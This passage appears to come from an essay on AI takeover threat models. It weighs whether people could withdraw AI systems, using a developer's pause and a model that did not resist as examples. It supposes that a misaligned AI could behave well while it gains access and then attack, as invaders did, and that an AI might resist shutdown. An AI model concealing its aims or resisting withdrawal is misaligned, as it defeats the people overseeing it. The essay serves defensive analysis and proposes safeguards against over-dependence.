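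OpenAI's decision to pause tool use by its most capable models in September 2026 is another limited example. A developer can suspend its own models' tool use without waiting for companies and governments to agree, so a pause is easier to start than the shutdown Sabien has in mind. But other developers' AIs remain in the economy, and those developers may gain customers during the pause.

Neither case involved an AI that resisted. Fable 5 did not try to stay online, threaten anyone or persuade its users to protest. No hospital or power grid had to run without any AI, either. These cases show that people can quickly withdraw a particular model when its developer cooperates and substitutes exist. They give little reason to be confident that people could do the same if every substitute were also under suspicion.

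### Is gradual granting an approach phase?

AI is spreading through society over years, and much of this happens in public, through product launches, government contracts and company announcements. This gives people time to respond, as the approach phase of a conquest does. If this spread counts as an approach phase, the premise that a takeover would come without warning is false, even for an AI that never escalates its privileges.

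Companies would give more access every year to a safe and useful AI, and also to a misaligned AI that behaved well. People would see much the same thing in both cases, and an observation is a warning only if it is more likely when there is danger than when there isn't. So the spread of AI shows that a takeover might become possible, but it is not evidence that anyone is attempting one.

The people who let Cortés and Pizarro approach had a similar problem, since an invader may behave like a guest until he attacks. But they could at least see that armed foreigners had arrived. With AI, people grant most of the access themselves, and each step looks like an ordinary purchase.

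A long, visible period can still help people who act before they see signs of hostility. A regulator can see that every bank in a country depends on the same model and require some of them to use another, without deciding whether the model is dangerous. A power company can refuse to connect an AI to its control room until its engineers have shown that they can run the grid for a week without one. Such rules would need to be in place before the dependence develops, because anyone who proposed them afterwards would face the same objection as the person who wants to remove the AI from Sabien's hospital.
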